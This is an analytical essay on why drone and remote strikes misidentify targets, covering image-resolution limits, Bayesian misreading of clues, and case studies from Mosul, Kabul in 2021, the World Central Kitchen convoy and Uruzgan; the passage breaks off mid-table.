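# Why target misidentification persists when people supervise sensors and classifiers

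## How a remote strike is decided and how often the target is wrong

Target misidentification means mistaking a person, vehicle or building for a lawful military target. It has killed civilians, aid workers and friendly troops, and it can happen without a drone. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, friendly fire caused 17 percent of American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, often because someone had mistaken friendly forces for a threat. Remote strikes, in which the people who choose and approve the target see it mostly on a screen, have left a fuller record of how the error happens than most kinds of fighting. That record includes full-motion video (the live picture, daylight or infrared, that an aircraft sends to its crew and to analysts elsewhere), typed chat logs and, usually, a written review when someone alleges that civilians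 died. Armed forces now also use software to label sensor data, and they rely on people in much the same roles to catch its mistakes.

### One strike, step by step

On 13 January 2017 a US drone crew was watching al-Faisaliya, a neighbourhood of East Mosul in Iraq, where Iraqi troops were 120 metres from Islamic State (ISIS) fighters. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) reconstructed the strike that followed for the New York Times from interviews with survivors and the military's confidential assessment, which the newspaper obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

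The crew typed that a man on a rooftop had a rifle leaning against the wall. They saw him fire south and two more men join him. The ground controller asked how much longer the aircraft could stay. After a man ran into a building and out again, the crew typed the building's "slant", their count of the men, women and children seen there. The released copy blacks out the numbers. The crew then typed the coordinates of what they now took for a building used by ISIS, and the controller gave clearance. The first weapon only partly brought the building down, so the crew hit it again after firing on men who ran through the area.

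Three families were sheltering inside, and eight civilians died. The strike team had reported no civilians in the vicinity. Reviewers who later watched the video saw four adults and four children moving in the ruins between the first and second hits. They concluded that the team had missed them because of the drone's angle.

More people are involved in a strike than appear in the chat log. Two articles by Air Force public affairs staff describe their roles, though both are publicity and so describe the chain as it is meant to work. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft and fires. An enlisted sensor operator points the cameras and, according to Thompson's *Cleared hot*, holds the laser crosshairs on the target until the missile arrives. According to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, a mission intelligence coordinator watches for changes in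 threats, terrain and weather and passes messages between the crew and the unit they are supporting, but does not operate either set of controls.

Screeners are imagery analysts at another site who watch the same feed and report by chat what it shows. Jones (2021) interviewed two drone operators for *'People's Lives Are in Your Hands'* and reports that an analyst may tell the sensor operator to zoom in, widen the shot or follow a particular moped. But screeners do not decide whether to strike, and they may have no direct line to the people who do. CNA notes that before a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, the screeners could reach the troops on the ground only through the drone crew, and that the troops never learned that the screeners had reported children.

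The crew's link to the ground is the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), the "ground controller" of the Mosul chat. When the pilot reports a target, the JTAC takes it to the ground force commander, who works with a military lawyer and a targeteer, who estimates the damage to people and property around the target. If the commander accepts that the target is valid and the expected harm proportionate, then in Thompson's account the request goes to the first one-star general up the chain. Once the strike is approved, the JTAC reads the pilot a standard attack brief, called a "nine-line", and clears the crew to fire. The JTAC can still call an abort, even after launch. If the missile is already in the air, the sensor operator moves the laser spot to ground where nobody will be hurt, and the missile follows it.

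Many people are involved in a strike, but their checks on the target are mostly not independent. The pilot, sensor operator and screeners are looking at the same picture from one aircraft, and the commander, who makes the formal decision, may know the target largely from others' descriptions. Much of the later checking is about the strike's effects. The targeteer estimates harm around the target, and the lawyer asks whether that harm is proportionate to the military gain. Neither calculation exposes a house wrongly labelled an ISIS post, because both can start from that label, counting the people inside as enemy and assuming a military gain that does not exist.

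### Minutes or months

The US military sorts strikes by how much time it has. *Dynamic* strikes go after targets that turn up in the course of operations. *Deliberate* strikes go after targets that staff have nominated, vetted and planned in advance. (The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) adopted the same pair of words to match its allies, having previously said "immediate" and "planned".)

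Dynamic strikes made up the overwhelming majority of the air war against ISIS, according to Khan. "Strike cells", remote operations rooms that brought together pilots, analysts, lawyers and controllers, found and hit these targets within minutes or hours. Under pressure, they were more likely to rely on an impromptu reading of the video. The person firing may also have very little time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards* describes a newly trained 23-year-old pilot who received a nine-line on first sitting down at the controls and fired less than ten minutes later. The pilot can have had hardly any part in choosing that target.

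A deliberate strike begins with a target database, in which analysts list sites and the function assigned to each. Planners draw strike lists from it. They may film a site for weeks or months, choose a weapon to suit the building, and estimate civilian casualties by computer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* reports that the Pentagon's 230-page manual for developing such targets warns of strategic damage when staff fail in due diligence.

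Milburn (2021), a retired officer with experience of strike decisions, argues in *Drone Strikes Gone Wrong* that deliberate strikes kill relatively few civilians. But at the strike sites that Khan investigated on the ground, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in other strikes. In January 2017, for instance, a planned attack on a "foreign fighter headquarters" in East Mosul killed 16 people in three civilian homes, while three ISIS buildings down the street were not hit.

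Extra weeks before a strike help planners count bystanders and pick a smaller bomb, but they help confirm the target's identity only if someone uses the time to recheck what the building is. In March 2017, US forces struck four sites in Tabqa, Syria, that they had listed as targets well in advance and held back from striking until allied troops were advancing on the city. Reviewers later found that the case for one "headquarters" rested on a single report, almost six months old, that an ISIS security chief had frequented the place. The files on a "weapons factory" were ten and twenty-eight months old, and they recorded that the building had previously been a bakery and food distribution centre.

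### What has to be identified

*JP 3-60* (2018), the U.S. Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting, defines a target as an entity or object "that performs a function for the adversary". *Positive identification* (PID) is therefore the required reasonable certainty that the thing in view performs such a function. This is easy to establish for a man firing at friendly troops but hard for a suspected headquarters, because a camera records walls, cars and people, and observers have to infer the building's function from them.

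For that inference, analysts rely on *pattern of life*, a picture of what people at a place normally do, built by watching them over time. If the same van delivers bread each morning, for example, a van at the door today is no reason for suspicion. One operator Jones interviewed said that crews watch some targets for weeks or months, and thought the eight hours of surveillance before the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021 was not very long.

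A *classifier* is software that assigns a label to an image or record, for example "truck" to a patch of an aerial photograph. A *false positive* is something that is not a target but gets labelled as one, whether by software or by a person. A special operations task force produced one without any software in November 2016, when it bombed an "explosives factory" north of Raqqa that reviewers later judged more likely to be a cotton gin.

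The *base rate* is the share of real targets among everything examined. If one car in a thousand carries a bomb, the base rate is 0.1 percent. When the base rate is this low, a clue can be true of the real target and still be almost no use for identifying it. Milburn points out that the description circulating before the Kabul strike, a white Toyota Corolla, loosely fitted one in five vehicles on Afghan roads. If one car in a thousand carried a bomb, about two hundred of the thousand would fit that description, and at least 199 of those would be harmless.

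### Different ways for a strike to go wrong

Civilians also die in strikes on genuine targets, and the statistics make sense only if these deaths are counted separately from those caused by misidentification. The most useful classification is in *“Mistakes” in War* (2024, *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, vol. 173), by Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, and Azmat Khan, the reporter behind the New York Times investigation. It describes five kinds of mistake, based on the military's released casualty assessments.

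- **Misidentification.** In September 2015 targeteers in Mosul saw up to seven men outside a villa, some of them opening and closing a gate for cars, and read this as access control at an ISIS coordination centre. They saw no weapons, which they did not find odd, since ISIS hid its weapons. The strike hit two family homes and killed four people.
- **Undetected civilians.** The target may be real, but the strike team does not know who else is there. In February 2017 planners approved a night strike on a Mosul hospital that they believed only ISIS was using, a week after analysts had looked at images of children there. At least four civilians died.
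- **Secondary explosions.** The weapon sets off explosives stored at the target. Before the bombing of a car-bomb factory at Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, the forecast of civilian deaths was zero. As many as 70 people were killed.
- **Late arrivals.** Someone walks into the target area after the weapon has left the aircraft, like the man pushing a cart past an ISIS mortar in March 2017.
- **Errors of proportionality.** The commander misjudges whether the expected harm is worth it. In November 2016 a strike levelled a house to kill two fighters who had tried to get into the compound, and killed eight members of the family hiding inside.

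Collateral damage and misidentification need different remedies. A second drone with a wider view can catch a late arrival, and a smaller warhead can spare the neighbours, but neither protects a family whose car the crew has mistaken for a target. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), written by the analyst Larry Lewis for the US Joint Staff, makes the same distinction and observes that the military had put considerable effort into addressing collateral damage but had given misidentification less attention.

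The categories overlap, though, and the choice between them sometimes depends on whose account one accepts. In July 2016 US special operations forces bombed what they took for three ISIS staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. A military investigation concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians had been "intermixed" with the fighters. By that finding, this was a case of undetected civilians. Villagers told Khan that ISIS had not been near the houses, and she documented more than 120 dead. On that account the targets were wrong, yet her article still discusses Tokhar under the failure to detect civilians. Classifying one such strike differently can substantially change any percentage based on deaths.

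### How common is it?

There are two main bodies of evidence, and on their face they disagree wildly.

The first is the New York Times's set of casualty files, which contains 1,311 of at least 2,866 US assessments of alleged civilian casualties from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the allegations as "credible", meaning more likely than not to be true. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found both the exact point of impact and surviving witnesses.

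| Kind of mistake | Share in the Pentagon's credible cases | Share at sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Undetected civilians | a fifth of cases | 37% of incidents, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | nearly a third of casualties | half of casualties |
| Late arrivals | more than half of cases, 10% of casualties | no figure given |
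| Errors of proportionality | at least a quarter of casualties | no figure given |

The casualty shares at the visited sites add up to more than 100 percent because one strike can go wrong in several ways. The proportionality figure is Hathaway and Khan's own calculation. Their figures for misidentification, however, are the newspaper's, so the law review article is no independent confirmation of them. (A draft of it also ties "nearly a third" of casualties to the incidents the military deemed credible. In Khan's original text that share belongs to the visited sites.)

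Both percentages rest on few cases. Four percent of 216 is about nine cases, and 17 percent is about six incidents out of 35 or ten out of 60. The higher figure also comes only from places where reporters could get in and find someone to talk to, so it is a poor basis for estimating the rate across the whole air war.

The second body of evidence is Lewis's work on Afghanistan. In a 2013 paper, he called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties there, and CNA, where he worked, later attributed to it about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces. This covers far more than drone strikes, including cases such as soldiers shooting a driver who did not stop at a checkpoint, a sniper killing a farmer with an object in his hand, and helicopters firing on a convoy. Reliable casualty numbers for Afghanistan exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. The main study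 behind the claim was a classified review that General David Petraeus had requested, as Lewis recounts in a passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many incidents it covered or how the analysts sorted them.

Part of the gap between 4 percent and half is real, since a nervous soldier at a checkpoint and a strike cell in Qatar face different problems. But a good part of it probably comes from how the mistakes were discovered. In Afghanistan, troops or local police were often nearby and could learn within the hour that the dead were farmers. In Iraq and Syria, reviewers mostly had video. Hathaway and Khan remark that the casualties the military is most likely to notice unprompted are people who enter the frame after the weapon has been released. This is consistent with late arrivals making up over half of the credible cases but only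 a tenth of the casualties. A man whom the crew wrongly took for a fighter still looks like one when a reviewer replays the footage, so the 4 percent is best read as a minimum. Lewis and a colleague argued in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that American reports should be expected to undercount misidentification systematically when few troops are on the ground.

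There is no public figure for the rate of misidentification per strike. The percentages above are all shares of the cases in which civilians were harmed, or of the casualties, and do not measure how many strikes went as intended. The closest figure to a rate is another finding by Lewis, based on military data on Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and reported by Common Dreams (2013), citing the Guardian. Lewis found that drone strikes were about ten times more likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties than conventional airpower, contrary to President Obama's claim that conventional airpower was less precise. This figure is a ratio of two unpublished rates, and it counts bystanders as well as misidentified people.

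Dividing the nine admitted misidentifications by the more than 50,000 airstrikes that American forces carried out in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over roughly five years would give a misleadingly low error rate. The nine come from less than half of the assessments, cover only two of the three countries, and include only allegations that the military accepted. They also leave out every wrong target where no civilian was harmed, such as a misidentified building that was empty, because an assessment begins with a report of casualties.

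## What drone video shows and what analysts read into it

Everyone who approves a remote strike depends on a picture, so their judgement can be no better than its detail allows. Engineers usually estimate that detail with *Johnson's criteria*, rules of thumb that John Johnson, a US Army night-vision scientist, published in 1958. As Leachtenauer (2003) explains in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, Johnson showed observers military vehicles through electronic viewing devices and moved each vehicle away until they could barely make it out. He then put a pattern of dark and light bars in the same view and made the bars finer until the observers could barely separate them. He measured the detail they had needed by counting how many of these *line pairs* (one dark bar plus one light bar) would fit across the vehicle's smallest dimension.

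| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs needed to succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A military vehicle is there | 1.0 |
| Recognition | It is a tank, a troop carrier or a truck | 4.0 |
| Identification | It is a particular model, such as an M-48 tank | 6.4 |

Suppose that each pixel of a drone's picture covers 5 cm of ground. A person 0.5 m wide then spans 10 pixels. A line pair takes at least two pixels, so the person spans 5 line pairs, enough for recognition more often than not but short of the mark for identification. The usual formula turns this into a probability. If *r* is the number of line pairs on the target divided by the number in the table, then

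P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

For identification, *r* is 5/6.4, or 0.78, which gives about a 31 percent chance of success. For recognition, *r* is 1.25, which gives about a 69 percent chance. A 90 percent chance of identification requires 1.75 times the tabulated detail, or about 11 line pairs, which means pixels little more than 2 cm across.

In Johnson's criteria, "identification" means naming the type of object. An observer who correctly identifies a car as a Toyota Corolla still knows nothing about the driver. Positive identification depends on what a person or building does for the enemy, which Johnson's criteria do not quantify at any resolution.

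The Johnson criteria are rough even for naming objects. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (2015), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, says that they no longer reflect what researchers know about finding targets, and that there has been little testing of the differences between human observers. In the experiments that Leachtenauer reanalysed, trained observers looking at the same vehicles differed by as much as 25 percentage points in accuracy. Some vehicles were also harder to name than others. Observers needed 18 line pairs to name a Soviet T-55 tank correctly half the time, but did well on the boxy American M-113 troop carrier with fewer than seven.

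Leachtenauer's explanation is that observers depend on the features that set one object apart from its likely rivals. The T-55, for example, looks much like the T-62 and the T-72, whereas the M-113 looks like nothing else in the set. If the distinguishing feature covers less than about one line pair, the size of the whole object hardly helps. This matters a great deal for strikes because a jug of water and a jug of explosive differ in their contents, which video doesn't show.

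### Small objects, steep angles and heat

Crews look for weapons more than any other clue, and a weapon is much smaller than a tank. For *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, Adomeit (2012) filmed a person in infrared holding each of 13 objects in front of the chest and asked 17 observers to name them. Adomeit took 0.24 m as the critical size of such an object. In the preliminary results, an observer needs 2.5 line pairs across the object to see that the person is carrying something, 3.5 to tell a weapon from civilian equipment and 5 to name the particular object, such as an AK-47 or an M-4 rifle. At 5 cm per pixel, the object spans 2.4 line pairs, so a crew would struggle to establish that the person is holding anything. Adomeit also notes that in wars without front lines nothing directly distinguishes friend from foe, and that a weapon is only one clue.

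The US Army has run a test closer to the real task. For *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (2010), Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues dressed seven actors as nine kinds of people, including a US soldier, an "urban insurgent", a contract labourer and a reporter, and filmed each one walking round a small square for ten seconds. The observers, mostly serving military personnel, had to score 95 percent on a qualifying test. They then chose one of the nine labels for each clip, which the researchers had blurred by varying amounts.

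Observers needed much less image detail with video than with stills. On the Army's newer scale of image detail, which does not count line pairs, they needed a score of 16 to succeed half the time with daytime infrared video and 63 with stills. Either the movement or the extra angles could explain the difference, because a still showed only one side of the actor and the video showed all of them. But the experiment is weaker evidence about telling fighters from civilians than its labels suggest, because the observers were matching costumes and props. Every "combatant" held an AK-47 or shouldered a rocket launcher, and the "non-combatants" carried things like brooms, shovels and microphone booms. The nine choices did not include an unarmed fighter or an armed guard on an aid convoy.

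Drones also make identification harder because they look down. Viewers can identify many vehicles from the side by their outline, but from overhead most outlines are rough rectangles, so viewers have to rely on smaller details on top. Leachtenauer cites work in which observers looking straight down needed about 30 scan lines across a tank, and at least 45 across trucks and engineering equipment. Those studies set a stricter pass mark than Johnson's, but even after conversion to his 50 percent standard, the trucks needed about twice the detail his criteria predict. Orientation also matters at lower angles. In one set of daylight images, observers made 65 errors on side views of vehicles and 180 on front and rear views, out of 432 attempts at each. A drone's slanting view also hides the ground behind walls, as in the East Mosul strike.

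Thermal infrared cameras work at night because they record heat instead of reflected light. They don't show an object's colour, and lettering or a painted emblem can disappear if it is as warm as the surface around it. Nine observers needed more detail to identify the same twelve vehicles in infrared images (11.5 line pairs) than in visible-light images (7.5), according to Leachtenauer. Misread infrared images contributed to the 2010 Uruzgan strike.

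Zooming in gives a crew more detail but shows less of the surroundings. One of the infrared cameras that Boettcher and colleagues used produces an image 640 pixels wide. At 5 cm per pixel, such a camera covers a strip of ground 32 m across, roughly a house and its yard. At 20 cm per pixel it covers 128 m, but the person from the first example shrinks to 1.25 line pairs, barely enough to detect. A crew with one camera therefore can't study what a man is holding and watch who is coming down the street towards him at the same time.

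### What a clue is worth

Better cameras would ease most of these problems. They would not settle what a car's stops mean, or why a man shut a gate, and for those questions analysts have to reason from clues. *Bayes' rule* is the standard account of how much a clue should change a belief. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a clue is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. If bombers drive at night four times as often as other people, driving at night has a ratio of 4. A clue that is equally common among bombers and everyone else has a ratio of 1 and should not make an analyst more or less suspicious, however sinister it looks.

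In an invented example, one car in a thousand in a city carries a bomb, so the odds for any given car start at 1 to 999. Analysts notice that one car fits an informant's description, which multiplies the odds by 10. It takes a winding route, which multiplies them by 1.5, and men load heavy containers into it, which multiplies them by 2. Together, these observations multiply the odds by 30, bringing them to 30 to 999. The probability that this car carries a bomb is now about 3 percent, which is still far too low to justify firing on it.

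To an analyst who is already convinced, the winding route in the same video looks like evasion and the containers look like explosives. This analyst treats each of the three observations as worth 10, so their product is 1,000, the odds are 1,000 to 999, and the probability is 50 percent.

*Confirmation bias* is letting a belief one already holds decide how strongly new evidence supports it. It is more specific than having a strong prior belief, which may be justified. In Bayes' rule, that belief is used once, as the starting odds. The convinced analyst uses it again when weighing the route and again when weighing the containers, and so counts it three times in this example. Analysts can avoid this by asking how often a harmless driver would do the same thing, but they can answer only if they know what harmless drivers in that city do all day, which is what a pattern of life is useful for.

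Multiplying the clues' likelihood ratios is valid only if the clues are independent of each other, both when the suspicion is true and when it is false. A man who gives his colleagues lifts will stop often, take detours and have people getting in and out with bags. These three behaviours have the same innocent cause, so multiplying their ratios counts it three times.

The starting odds also matter. Suppose an earlier, mistaken report had led the analysts to start at odds of 1 to 3, a one-in-four chance. The same three clues, weighed correctly, would raise the odds to 10 to 1, or 91 percent. So a team can reach false certainty by misreading the clues, or by reading them correctly but starting from a mistaken estimate. There are signs that both happened in Kabul in August 2021.

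### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, while American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at one of the airport's gates. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for a US-based food charity, as he arrived home.

Three official accounts cover what happened in between, two of which are only partly public. General Frank McKenzie, who led US Central Command, gave a timeline in a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). His command's investigation stayed unpublished until the New York Times sued and obtained 66 partly blacked-out pages, which Khan (2023) describes in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a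 second investigation, which remains classified apart from what he told reporters and a one-page summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

In the 36 hours before the strike, according to McKenzie, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some of it corroborated the drone video and some conflicted with it. The intelligence repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The strongest lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using, and as many as six Reaper drones watched it on the morning of the 29th. At 8:52 a white Corolla pulled up there, and the drones followed it for eight hours.

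The table sets the observations from that day beside what the strike team made of them and what reporters and investigators later established.

| Time | What the team saw | How the team read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | Two men stop at the compound and take a bag | Contact with ISIS-K planners | Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop from his boss's home |
| 11:19 am | Three men unload bags and jugs | Possibly an ISIS-K leader's delivery, which an intelligence report mentioned at about this time | They were at the charity's office |
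| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Men load the boot of the car | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking canisters of water home |
| Through the day | The car makes many stops and lets men out | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work |
| 4:51 pm | The car backs into a walled yard and someone shuts the gate | A staging post with accomplices | Ahmadi had come home to his family |

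The investigation pages that Khan obtained show how heavily analysts relied on descriptions of the way people moved. Analysts judged one package to be explosive because of its "careful handling and size". The pages describe another box being put into the car "gingerly". But people also handle laptops carefully, and two people watching the same movement can disagree about whether it is careful. One official told the investigators that the belief in a staging post came largely from seeing someone shut the gate right after the car and someone run in the courtyard.

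The same record includes many details that fitted a working day better than an attack. The car entered a shopping mall's parking garage and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, though the Taliban were ISIS-K's enemies. In the last hour before the strike, it dropped off its passengers one by one. None of this proves innocence, but an analyst weighing both explanations would have had to count some of it as evidence against an attack. Instead, analysts treated the stops as evidence of evasion.

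The number of reports made matters worse. The team had more than 60 to compare with eight hours of errands, so a coincidence was likely. The 11 o'clock delivery looks like one. Men were carrying jugs out of Ahmadi's car at about the time the team received intelligence that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul.

At 4:53 pm, two minutes after the car reached the yard, a single Hellfire missile hit it, killing three men and seven children. According to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, Ahmadi's sons Zamir, Faisal and Farzad were 20, 16 and 10, his cousin Naser was 30, and the five other children were between 2 and 7. The team had reported two adult men at the scene and believed the area was clear of civilians. In the Kabul strike, the team therefore both misidentified the car and failed to detect the people around it.

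Video from the Kabul strike showed evidence of a child two minutes before launch, Said told reporters in a briefing covered by Stars and Stripes (2021). He insisted that it was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for it. He later told the New York Times that four adults and two children were in view nine seconds before launch, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. Children were also visible from a separate CIA drone moments before impact, by the account Khan confirmed, but the warning did not reach the strike team in time.

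Central Command later released about 25 minutes of footage, so the public can judge the pictures to some extent. The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* reports that the images are at times hard to make out, and that one video in colour shows slightly more than another. Said's description of the child as easy to miss is therefore plausible, but the poor visibility is also a reason to distrust the team's confidence that nobody else was there. If live viewers notice a half-hidden child one time in five, they will see nothing in 80 percent of the cases where a child is present and in all the cases where none is. Seeing nothing then lowers the odds that a child is present by only 20 percent, so the team learns very little from it. Analysts going through the footage frame by frame needed two to three hours to conclude that the strike had killed three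 children.

After the strike, the team saw a fireball bigger than a Hellfire should make and took it as confirmation that the car held explosives. Experts in the first investigation disagreed about its source, and by mid-September Central Command thought the most likely cause was a propane tank just behind the car. A large fireball is good evidence of a bomb only where fuel and cooking gas are rare, and this strike hit a family's yard, where they are common.

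Said placed the mistake near the start. In remarks quoted in Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, he saw no reason to doubt the intelligence itself and blamed its "correlation" with a specific house and a specific car. The available facts mostly support this. The day after the strike, someone fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the suspected compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The warning was apparently sound, but the drones were tracking the wrong car. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes Said confirming that they never picked up the right one.

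McKenzie still maintained that the compound was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K, but the Times found that the building Ahmadi had visited was his boss's home. If the Times is right, the team had made its first mistake by 8:52 a.m. and began the day greatly overestimating the odds that Ahmadi was linked to ISIS-K. That mistake does not excuse the team's later readings, but even a careful team that started with those odds could have convinced itself that the strike was justified.

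### Whether Kabul was an exception

Said repeatedly described the strike as unique and warned against generalising from it. The argument has some force, because this was a self-defence strike three days after a massacre, with another attack apparently on its way. *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) quotes Said as saying he had "the luxury of time" to study over weeks what the team had to digest in hours. On this view, other strikes allow longer surveillance and so a better chance to catch the error. Said found no violation of law, called the outcome an honest mistake and thought the team's conclusion "not unreasonable" given the information it had.

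McKenzie's briefing is hard to reconcile with this. He stressed that it "was not a rushed strike", because the team had followed the car for eight hours and checked it against all the available intelligence. Minutes later, asked about future operations, he blamed "extreme time pressure" and said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements could be true in a narrow sense, since eight hours is too short to learn a stranger's habits, but then those hours should have added little to anyone's confidence. One witness also told Central Command's investigators that new intelligence received before the launch indicated that the airport attack had been postponed until the following day. The team went ahead partly because it feared losing the car.

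Critics think the method was at fault. In Just Security, a former official who had watched many hours of drone footage asks how driving the country's most common car, collecting a bag and filling water containers could have counted as confirmation. The former official adds that the team did not know one of the stops was the office of an American charity, which it might have learned from a list of aid offices but not from more hours of video. Micah Zenko, a political scientist quoted in The Intercept, accepts that the pressure was real and that people primed to look for a car bomb will take mental shortcuts. But he says that reviews after earlier strikes made the same recommendations, and that the problem is almost always in the assessment of intelligence, which officials decline to discuss. The New York Times report by Cooper and Schmitt (2021) includes a similar complaint on behalf of the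 survivors, that such errors are "all too common".

The dispute is about whether more time would have corrected the reading of the clues. The planned strike on the Mosul villa in 2015 is a fair test because nobody was in a hurry, yet targeteers still took men opening and closing a gate for a sign of the enemy. The same mistake was made under time pressure in Kabul six years later, when a man shutting a gate was taken within two minutes to be part of an attack plot. This comparison favours the critics, as does Khan's earlier finding that misidentification was as common in planned strikes as in hasty ones at the sites she visited. Haste probably explains why nobody caught the error in Kabul, but not why the gate was treated as evidence.

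Said's verdict of "not unreasonable" raises another concern, about the US standard for a self-defence strike, which was reasonable certainty that the target was right. If a team can meet that standard with a common car, some jugs and a gate, then it measures how sincerely people believe something and how conscientiously they followed the steps, not how often such beliefs are correct. Said did recommend procedures against confirmation bias, including a form of red team (people whose job is to argue the other side), but only for urgent strikes in cities.

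### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars in Gaza belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another within minutes, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had cleared the convoy's movements with the Israeli military. Four days later, the military published a summary of its own inquiry, which is the main source for what the drone team believed.

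By that account the team saw a gunman on one of the aid trucks the cars were escorting, and then a second. When the cars left the warehouse where the trucks had unloaded, a commander wrongly assumed that the gunmen were inside and belonged to Hamas. Officers told journalists that the team also thought it saw someone carry a gun into a car, but that the object was probably a bag. The charity's logo was on the roof, but the drone's camera could not pick it up in the dark. The inquiry called the strikes a serious violation of the military's own procedures, and the military dismissed two officers.

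Several of the limits described above applied here. The thermal image did not show the one marking meant to be seen from aircraft, and a hand-held object was too small to identify reliably. The larger error was in what the team inferred. In Kabul, nobody saw a weapon on Ahmadi, whereas the team in Gaza correctly identified a man with a gun but misjudged his allegiance. A gun is weak evidence of allegiance, with a low likelihood ratio, if many aid convoys have armed guards. The commander then extended the label from the men on the truck to the passengers in the cars, much as the American team had extended its suspicion of Ahmadi to a relative standing in his yard.

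Mark Binskin, a retired head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the case for the Australian government because one of the dead was Australian. In his public report of August 2024, he broadly agreed with the Israeli findings. He concluded that the Israeli military had not knowingly targeted the charity, and that locally hired armed guards had made it look as though Hamas was present in the convoy. World Central Kitchen had already said that the military could not credibly investigate itself and had called for an independent commission. Binskin's agreement carries some weight because he watched the drone footage himself, but his review was not the independent commission the charity had called for, and he depended on the access Israel gave him.

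## How doubts are lost between analyst, crew and commander

The analysts who followed a white Corolla through Kabul in 2021 misread most of what they saw, but before an earlier strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, some analysts got an important part right. On 21 February 2010, they reported a child beside the target three hours before American helicopters destroyed it. They later objected that the supposed attackers were driving away, but the strike went ahead.

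Unusually, outsiders can follow both reports almost minute by minute. Major General Timothy McHale investigated for the American command in Afghanistan, and his file of about 2,000 pages of interviews, chat messages and maps is now public, with parts blacked out. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) provides the official transcript of what the drone crew said on the radio and to one another. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), the geographer Derek Gregory uses both sources to build a timeline of the night.

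### Looking for "enough to engage"

Twelve US Special Forces soldiers, with about 50 Afghan police and troops, had landed in the dark near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. They heard intercepted Taliban radio calls to gather for an attack. The crew of an AC-130, a large aircraft with side-firing guns, then spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. The only connection between the vehicles and the radio calls was that they were in the same area. But at 0455 the JTAC, who was the team's link to the aircraft, told the gunship's crew that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to "work on trying to get enough to engage".

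The gunship's crew could not make out weapons on their cameras, so they suggested checking with a Predator drone flown from Nevada. Within a couple of minutes of the drone's arrival, its pilot reported "definite tactical movement", though he could not identify any weapons.

The crew spent much of the next hour looking for guns. Several passengers had a cold patch on the chest in the infrared picture, and the pilot said that people there had lately been wrapping weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. The sensor operator recalled that another crew had watched some men for hours without seeing a rifle, and that photographs of the dead later showed they had been armed.

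The possibility that armed men are hiding their guns is a fair reason not to be reassured when no weapon is visible, but it can't be a reason to become more suspicious. Armed men who hide their guns are at most as likely as unarmed men to show no gun, so under Bayes' rule, seeing no gun has a likelihood ratio of 1 or less for armed versus unarmed.

The crew made the same kind of mistake with other clues. When the passengers got out to pray at 0617, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban do, though devout Muslims ordinarily start the day with prayer. The lead screener told McHale that analysts were taught to regard prayer as a sign of a coming attack. The crew also took a spot on the infrared image of a truck to be "all their guns". When passengers later climbed out without rifles, the crew assumed the rifles were still in the vehicles.

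In fact the passengers were unarmed Hazaras, members of a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, according to Holder (2021) in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*. They were travelling to Kandahar together and in the dark because they feared the Taliban.

### What became of the child

The screeners were at Hurlburt Field in Florida. They could type messages to the drone crew and to a Special Operations headquarters at Kandahar, but had no direct link to the JTAC. The table traces their report of a child from their first message to the JTAC's reply.

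| Time | Who was speaking, and to whom | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 0536 | Screeners to the crew | At least one child near the SUV |
| 0537 | Screeners to the crew | The child is helping men load the SUV |
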